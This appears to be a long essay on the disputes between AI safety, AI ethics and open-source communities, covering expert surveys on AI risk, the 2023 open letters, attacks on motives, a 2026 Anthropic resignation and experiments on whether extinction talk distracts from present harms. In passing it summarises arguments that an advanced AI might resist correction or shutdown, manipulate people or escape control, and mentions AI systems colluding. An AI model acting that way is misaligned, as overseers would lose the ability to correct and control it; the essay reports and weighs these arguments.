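People who rarely write papers together may still agree. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the picture of two hostile camps is largely a stereotype. They accept that safety researchers think it much more likely than ethics researchers do that someone will build an AI nobody can control. Safety researchers also tend to focus on the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already disadvantaged. But members of both communities want regulation and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. Other questions, such as whether open models are dangerous, divide each community.

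Bristow and colleagues fear that sorting everyone into two camps would leave fewer "surprising validators", people who can make one group's ideas credible to another. Their essay draws on published arguments and does not count how many people hold each view. The large share of mixed authors in the network study gives the essay some support.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 papers from the main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and research institutes. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and recorded the risks and remedies it covered. Both communities study unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and how to explain models' decisions. Ethics researchers are almost the only ones who study how people can appeal against automated decisions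 or what happens to workers managed by software, and safety researchers are almost the only ones who study AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another.

Ethics and safety researchers can work on the same problem for different reasons. Ethics researchers usually want to explain a system's behaviour so that people can hold somebody accountable after it fails, whereas safety researchers want to explain it in order to prevent the failure. The wording of safety abstracts has moved closer to that of ethics abstracts over the years, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. They also assume two camps from the start, with no open-source category, and count EleutherAI, the volunteer group that built open language models, as a safety organisation.

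Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the divide: trying to discredit the other side, avoiding the subject, sharing a venue but working separately, and collaborating on common problems while arguing openly about the rest. Sharing a venue resembles what Abbott called a division of labour, with one group taking fairness and the other alignment. But in Abbott's version each part depends on the others, whereas here nobody might ask how the parts interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer collaboration, but concede that confrontation can be more useful when a compromise would let companies look responsible without changing much.

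The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was set up to bring the communities together. Roytburg and Miller, who published their study in its conference proceedings in July 2026, noted that even IASEAI's call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting most of them through the IASEAI conference. The interviewees were glad that such meetings existed, but one said that "the safety groups have money and presence" there, and another that the bridging "didn't quite work this year".

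Two remarks are thin evidence, especially from a study mainly about research with human participants. The study's survey is more informative. It found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than those who studied governance or the social side of AI. Respondents were mostly people willing to attend a joint conference, so the gap may well be wider elsewhere. Cost could partly explain the gap. One interviewee put the price of a computational paper at less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost $300,000.

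### Does any group speak for AI researchers?

Only about 6 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller started with were about safety or ethics. Most AI researchers probably belong to neither community. Their opinions matter because each group gains authority if the wider profession seems to share its fears.

Several surveys have asked experts for their views on AI risk. The best known is by AI Impacts, a Californian research group, which ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 and describes it in its *FAQ*. The AI Impacts figures below are from 2023. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that a team at University College London (UCL) carried out in mid-2024. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked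 experts to compare 24 kinds of risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, all published at leading venues | The probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median of 5 per cent, mean of 16.2 per cent |
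| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers, of whom 3,718 answered this question | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4 per cent named existential risk |
| Field | 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers | Whether they agree with nine statements about advanced AI | 77 per cent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts on AI and its risks | The probability of various levels of harm from each risk by 2030 | At least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks |

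The 5 per cent chance of extinction reported by AI Impacts is compatible with the UCL survey, in which only about one respondent in thirty named existential risk as the main worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The questions also differed: AI Impacts raised the subject itself and asked how likely the outcome was, whereas the UCL team asked what came to mind first.

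People asked for a probability will give one even if they have hardly thought about the question, and the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The mean is three times the median because some respondents gave very high figures. Answers also vary with the wording. AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways, and the share who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that median forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI and the full automation of labour were about 69 years apart, although the two sound similar.

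O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions hide how uncertain researchers are and leave no room for other concerns. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. But a question that asks for one worry misses a respondent's second and third, and somebody has to sort the answers into categories. The UCL team counted "alignment and control", at 4.0 per cent, separately from existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that, partly for this reason, the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story".

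O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the safety community's emphasis on extinction. But the ethics community's concerns were little more common as respondents' main worry. Bias was the main worry for 4.5 per cent, privacy for 4.0 per cent and inequality for 3.8 per cent. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent) and misuse (9.9 per cent), which all three communities discuss. Open-source developers can claim the clearest support, since most respondents agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. But the survey did not define "open source", so people who disagree about what openness requires could all have agreed.

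Answers in Field's survey also depended on phrasing. Of the respondents, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve study. Respondents leaned towards one of two views, that AI is a tool people can control or that it will become an agent beyond their control.

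The respondents who worried least also knew the least about safety research. About 63 per cent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's argument about why machines might resist being switched off, or knew only the name. Field concludes that safety researchers need to explain their concepts better. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, which could also explain the pattern. The sample was small as well. Only a tenth of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

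The alarming estimates in the study by Saeri and colleagues depend heavily on its definition of catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. This is far short of extinction, and a financial crisis that killed no one could qualify. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts in this study gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest probability of causing a catastrophe, at 21.5 per cent. But they evidently did not see catastrophe as a matter for the safety community alone, because their estimates for inequality and unemployment, and for environmental harm, stayed above 10 per cent even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

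When the AI researchers surveyed chose their three greatest concerns, no risk was chosen by a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent, which is the open-source community's usual fear.

The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the event began, in answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Views also differ by employer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but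 academics were more sceptical than staff at frontier companies that it would lead to explosive progress. The UCL sample, 77 per cent of which came from universities and research organisations, may therefore understate the concerns of the people closest to the most capable models.

Opinions also go out of date quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047. The UCL researchers gave their answers in the summer of 2024, before most of the advances that now worry their colleagues.

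## How do the groups deny one another's authority?

Surveys do not show AI researchers united behind any of the three communities, so each has to win its authority in public. Each does this partly by trying to persuade people not to listen to the others, questioning their credentials, motives or reasoning. Much of this looks like Gieryn's boundary work, though applying his idea to all three communities is again an interpretation.

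### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. If the laboratories did not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would agree on safety rules for advanced AI. The letter warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". It also called for watermarks, audits and legal liability, which many ethics researchers support. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Bengio; the entrepreneur Elon Musk; Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics; and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had released an open image generator.

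The first footnote of the "AI Pause" letter cites "Stochastic Parrots" to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be very dangerous, but "Stochastic Parrots" denies that language models understand words. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, replied on 31 March that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that use it. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they listed exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, also quotes them as blaming the fear of runaway AI on "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", which holds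 that protecting the people of the far future should be a moral priority now.

Each side left the other out of its solution. The campaigners for a pause wanted laboratories and unnamed independent experts to write the safety rules, and gave no role to workers or people harmed by AI systems. Gebru and her colleagues dismissed "powerful digital minds" as imaginary, which left safety researchers with nothing to study, without addressing the arguments that somebody might build such minds. Yet the two sides agreed on several remedies. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the campaigners replied that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges" and pointed to their own support for rules on present harms.

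The people who signed also had a wider range of concerns than one would expect from the argument about them. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed or surveyed 37 of them and summarised the results in Communications of the ACM. Many did not expect a pause, or even want one, and existential risk was not their main worry. They signed because companies were releasing models that nobody properly understood, and they talked about misinformation, unemployment and the working conditions of people who label training data. These 37 are a tiny fraction of the signatories, but their concerns overlap a good deal with those in the reply.

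The next public text, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, was a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. The center explains in its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it hard to voice such fears, and that it wanted signatories to see how many others shared them. The short text also let people sign without agreeing on how AI might cause extinction or what to do about it.

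The statement drew much of its force from its signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that they included the two most cited computer scientists, the people who wrote the standard textbooks and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The website divides signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, under "AI Scientists", and Martin Hellman, who won computer science's highest award for his work on cryptography, under "Other Notable Figures". The press release says that addressing present harms is crucial, but the statement does not mention them.

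Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna responded in Scientific American that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography were the real threat and that extinction was an imagined one. Gebru signed a separate statement on AI harms, which Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared on Twitter. But VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Nelson then cited her own working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards were both urgent.

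### Who is qualified to speak?

In the mid-2010s, many of the best-known warnings about AI came from people who were famous for something else. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos called them "prestigious commentators" in a 2019 article about the years 2014 to 2018. Stephen Hawking was a physicist and Musk made cars and rockets, but the press and policymakers took them seriously when they described AI as a threat to humanity. Galanos described this as expanding expertise, which is close to what Gieryn called expansion. AI researchers could easily reply that the alarm came from people outside the field.

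Critics found it much harder to dismiss warnings about AI as coming from outsiders after May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google and began giving such warnings himself. Two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), responded in *No need to wait for the future* that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They could hardly call Hinton an outsider, so they treated the subject of his warnings as unscientific instead.

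Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, says in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that tech workers "lack formal training in ethics" and so should not lead public debates on the subject. They may explain what choices arise within AI. She adds that industry leaders have a conflict of interest, and that most people in the industry need not fear that a biased program will refuse them a loan or parole. In Abbott's terms, Jecker would give technologists an advisory role and let ethicists lead.

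Jecker's argument works better for some questions than for others. Training in ethics should help somebody weigh an injustice that is certain against a small chance of disaster, but it helps much less in judging whether engineers could keep control of a very capable machine. The charge about conflicts of interest also applies to Jecker's own example of a good direction for AI, a partnership between her university and the University of Tsukuba in Japan, in which Amazon and Nvidia have invested.

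Safety researchers sometimes complain in return that ethicists offer principles no engineer could implement. Mittelstadt made much the same criticism of his own field in a 2019 article, arguing that AI developers had borrowed the principles of medical ethics without the conditions that make them work in medicine: a common aim, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability. But the complaint is unfair to ethics researchers who audit products, as *Gender Shades* did. Safety researchers themselves do not yet know how to implement their central proposal, making a superhuman system reliably do what people intend.

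Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, would rather hear from engineers. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) imagines a country that has sidelined its aviation engineers and pays young bloggers to worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and use drones to wipe out humanity. Meanwhile, real drones fall on shoppers and hit airliners, and the bloggers share houses and parties with the drone companies' staff. Greenwood has a point about ordinary engineering, which Khlaaf also made about the Hugging Face incident. But the analogy is weak where it compares superintelligent AI to the dogs, because no company is trying to breed such dogs, while several are spending enormous sums trying to build AI that outperforms people.

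The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, who signed the pause letter, also takes engineers as his model. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's booster seals warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled the engineers after officials at NASA, the American space agency, expressed disdain for their advice, and seven people died. Price compares the scientists who fear advanced AI to these ignored engineers, whereas Greenwood compares them to cranks who took the engineers' jobs. Price admits that his comparison is imperfect, because the engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has yet designed a superintelligence.

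### Motives and labels

Critics of the pause letter soon examined its funding. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that it helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Evidence about motives cannot settle whether such talk actually distracts people or protects companies.

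Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and attacked the safety community's intellectual origins. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope technology will transform humanity or carry it into space. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do almost any mental task, through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test a system only if they know what it is for.

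Torres (2026) restates the argument about AI safety's intellectual origins in *AI Safety, Explained*. On Torres's account, Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for anything that would prevent a utopia of digital posthumans. By that definition, an AI counts as safe if it brings about that utopia. Torres concludes that, because posthumans would replace human beings, the traditional aims of AI safety are "broadly pro-extinctionist".

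As Torres says, Bostrom counted the loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, but his definition also covers the annihilation of intelligent life, which a person can want to avoid without wanting to become posthuman. Yudkowsky, whom Torres treats as a leading member of the movement, has argued since 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which would at least postpone the utopia. The recommendation to build only systems that engineers can test deserves attention regardless of one's view of the history.

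Some supporters of open models attack the other two communities at once. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI and has defended open models, listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among enemy ideas in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a narrower libertarian argument that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Hinton, by contrast, has compared releasing large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. If the comparison holds, the relevant experts are the people who control weapons, and open-source developers' experience of sharing software counts for very little.

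The safety community also has unflattering names for its critics. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, separate "denialists", who dismiss the dangers altogether, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. They then sort both groups' objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the objectors are wrong. The word "denialist" also recalls people who reject climate science, where the evidence is far stronger than it is for AI risk. They first promise to reveal the critics' motivations but later say, more reasonably, that they cannot comment in good faith on whether anyone has a hidden agenda.

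### What "doomers" argue

"Doomer" was once slang for someone who expected oil shortages to end industrial civilisation, and it now usually means someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. The word suggests a person who has given up, but most people given the label are campaigning for laws, treaties or research, which would be pointless if they thought disaster was inevitable. It also groups people who think extinction is almost certain with people who put the chance at one in ten.

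The argument behind the label is that companies are trying to build machines that outperform people at nearly everything, and may soon succeed, but nobody yet knows how to make such a machine reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If Bostrom is right, a machine with different goals would resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it. None of these steps is about anyone's way of life. A critic can reject any of them, and some do so in detail.

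Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He has argued that language models understand little about the physical world and cannot really plan, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make advanced systems safe while developing them, as they did with jet engines.

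The point about planning is much less convincing now that AI agents carry out long hacking operations. Bostrom's paperclip example had already answered the point about domination, since the AI in it does not have the goal of ruling anyone. The comparison with jet engines is more persuasive. People usually learn from small failures before large ones, and some safety researchers expect the same of AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy note that one of them, Rohin Shah, put the chance of things going well by default at 90 per cent. They reply that methods of controlling AI systems may take longer to invent than the systems themselves, and that people should prepare before a failure happens, as they would buy an extinguisher before a fire.

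Some of the pause letter's critics disputed its reasoning. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs are real concerns, but they think the letter misdescribes each of them. For example, they were more worried about people relying on tools that make mistakes than about deliberate propaganda. Researchers can test that claim by looking at how people use the tools, without considering anyone's funding or friends.

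Price argues that decision-makers should ignore "noise" about the character of the people who warn them, including attacks on their motives, unless it affects the credibility of the advice. He adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every ten million flights, and Price thinks people should accept no greater risk from a technology that might kill everybody. Critics who want to set the danger aside must therefore be extremely sure that they are right, and *Nature*'s editors had no basis for that certainty.

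One objection is that a low enough bar would let anyone stop anything by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price answers that the probabilities under discussion are far from tiny, and that people should rely on experts to tell serious warnings from fanciful ones. But he says to listen to experts only "insofar as you can tell who they are", and the three communities disagree about who they are. Price's principle makes a good case for investigating the danger, but it does much less to show which precautions would do more good than harm, since a policy can have disastrous effects too.

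People who can check an argument do not need to trust the person making it, so it does not matter whether that person lives in a group house or belongs to a strange movement. But most people cannot check what happens inside an AI company and have to rely on insiders' testimony. It is then fair to ask about the insiders' money, loyalties and shared beliefs.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and often sounded calmer in the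 press than in private. By his account, many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but thought they must build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon wrote that he was optimistic about coordination, so he was hardly a doomer in the fatalistic sense. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. Preventing a global race might require more, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

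Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the overnight reach of Coxon's posts at more than 100 million people. By 25 September they had 173 million views, though one person can account for several. Other insiders had resigned over safety before, but it was unusual for so many former colleagues to agree in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's alignment lead put the chance of extinction this decade above 10 per cent, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei nevertheless published a plan to keep building. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development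 and ban superintelligence, and dozens of other members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action.

The backlash against Coxon's thread began within days. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how the researcher Parker Thayer traced who had shared the posts in their first few minutes. Thayer found "AI doomers" whose organisations shared funders with one another and with Anthropic, and concluded that the thread was the start of a sophisticated publicity operation to help Democrats regulate AI. Musk agreed that someone had long been preparing the ground for a "psy op" (psychological operation). Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, and by 2026 he owned a company that builds frontier models.

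Thayer's suspicion may have had some basis. Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, alleged on the conservative site RedState that a public relations firm had helped Coxon, although he had denied having outside help. Torres, from the opposite end of politics, also saw "what appears to be a coordinated effort". If Smith is right, people have reason to trust Coxon's word less. But Hubinger and Amodei, under their own names, had confirmed much of what he said. A company might gain from making its product sound powerful, but it is harder to see what it gains when a senior researcher announces that it has no plan for controlling the product.

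The political scientist David Karpf accepts that the insiders are sincere but does not trust them. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) calls them "ideologues" rather than impartial experts, because nearly all belong to the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and have talked one another into the same conclusions. He is right that agreement among friends does not make a belief true, but he overstates how uniform the insiders are. He says they want the industry to regulate itself, or at best to write the rules that governments then adopt, yet the pause campaigners had asked for new regulators and, if necessary, a government moratorium.

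*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, compared AI safety experts to the people who had earlier advised social media companies on disinformation, whom the group considers censors. It described some of the experts as "regulatory migrants" from that field. It also attacked the organisation METR, which had just reviewed the Hugging Face incident. One of its reasons was that METR's chief executive had once supported open borders, which has no bearing on the quality of METR's tests.

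### Who drove the backlash?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Four of these were that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", criticism of METR, and the claim that existing liability law could take the place of new regulation. All four had been around for a long time and rose sharply just after Coxon resigned.

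Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake in the outcome. Johnston lists Andreessen's firm, the *All-In* podcast, political groups that the AI industry supports, and the White House, which shared a post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Johnston also found prolific critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who regard talk of extinction as corporate hype.

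The analysis shows that well-connected people pushed the backlash hard. It cannot show how typical they were of AI safety's critics, because Johnston chose accounts that took part in the backlash rather than sampling all critics. The sudden rise in posts does not prove coordination either. Any event that 100 million people hear about will set off a burst of comment, and Coxon's supporters presumably posted more that week too. A fairer test would have collected posts from both sides in the same way and compared how many came from accounts with a financial interest.

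Johnston has his own stake in this, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. He concedes that well-funded groups also promote the safety side and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion, but says the charge of running a concerted campaign applies equally to the accusers. His evidence is about who was speaking and does not refute their arguments. "Doomer cult" is only an insult, but the claim that courts could deal with AI companies under existing liability law is a serious proposal. Its weakness is that a court can award damages only after the harm has happened and if someone has survived to sue.

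## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

According to the distraction argument, focusing on existential risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms. Critics have made this argument in much the same form since 2023, including *Nature*'s editors in June of that year. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the one-sentence statement on extinction, argued that other risks were as important and "much more urgent", because people could misuse AI long before it could act alone.

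Coxon's resignation revived the argument. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that offering people a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and war machines while executives get rich. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks but thought constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. In November, Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reported the same complaint from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school.

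Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies benefit from frightening people about their own products. When AI executives warn that their systems could wipe out civilisation, discrimination and deepfakes look small by comparison, and the warning implies that only the people who built such powerful systems can control them. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with how other industries have responded to concerns about harm. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and even nuclear companies have always played down the risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone planned the AI industry's strategy in secret,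 and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked.

Müller and Spielkamp write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously, but wants the debate to be about who is responsible for AI.

The critics are making four separate claims: that talk of existential risk displaces present harms in public concern, news coverage, research funding and lawmakers' time. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the public might worry about biased software as much as ever while lawmakers spend their time on bioweapons instead.

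### What distraction requires

Talk of extinction can crowd out present harms only if the two compete for a more or less fixed amount of attention. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that people and institutions have finite attention. That is true, but the share that goes to AI can grow. AI received far more attention after ChatGPT than before, and some of it must have come from unrelated subjects. Richards and his colleagues were worried about climate change and pandemics as well as the present harms of AI.

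The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms also assumes that the two concerns need different remedies. If the same audit would catch both a biased model and a dangerous one, effort spent on either concern helps with both. Some researchers think each concern can strengthen the case for acting on the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other threats to humanity worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust the news might cope badly with a pandemic. Someone who fears extinction would then have a reason to care about misinformation now.

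But the overlap is far from complete. Many AI companies publish frameworks that specify which dangerous capabilities would require them to add safeguards. Silva (2026) points out in *Whose Safety?*, a study written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that under most of them discrimination would not trigger safeguards. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. A company could comply fully with most of the others and still release a model that ranks black job applicants lower.

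In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument formally, in two steps. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The first step is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

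Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first step. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives have long dominated debates about their own industries, usually by playing dangers down. Companies that exaggerated the danger would also risk more regulation, since frightened voters might demand it. The researchers conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, although they accept that some distraction may occur. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a government might have to choose between the two goals.

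Their analysis shows how little evidence the critics had offered, but that doesn't mean the critics were wrong. Some of its evidence is also out of date. It cites Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a California bill on catastrophic risk as an example of politicians staying focused on the present, but Newsom signed a different law on the subject a year later.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine two arguments that existential risk needs little attention. One is that AI could destroy humanity only with the help of human recklessness, malice or folly, so people should work on those failings, which they already have reason to do. But somebody has to study the possible catastrophes to learn which failings matter. And if every conceivable cause counts as a human failing, the argument is trivial.

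The other is that people could intervene at several points, by declining to build a superintelligence, keeping it away from weapons, or switching it off. The last two may not help much, because a machine that greatly surpassed people could manipulate them or get resources without their help. Declining to build it looks more promising, but that is close to what the pause campaigners wanted.

### Public concern

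Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on an early test of the distraction argument by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and leans towards the safety community. In late 2023, Grunewald compared several indicators before and after that spring, when extinction risk from AI became news. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen, and prominent ethics advocates were gaining Twitter followers faster. Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected other searches, allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation.

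Grunewald considered each of these indicators weak evidence, because other events could have affected both kinds of search. Interest in present harms might also have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Experiments avoid that difficulty. In the first half of 2024, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much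 each would matter if it happened.

The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. A dash means the article reports no result, and an asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
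|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

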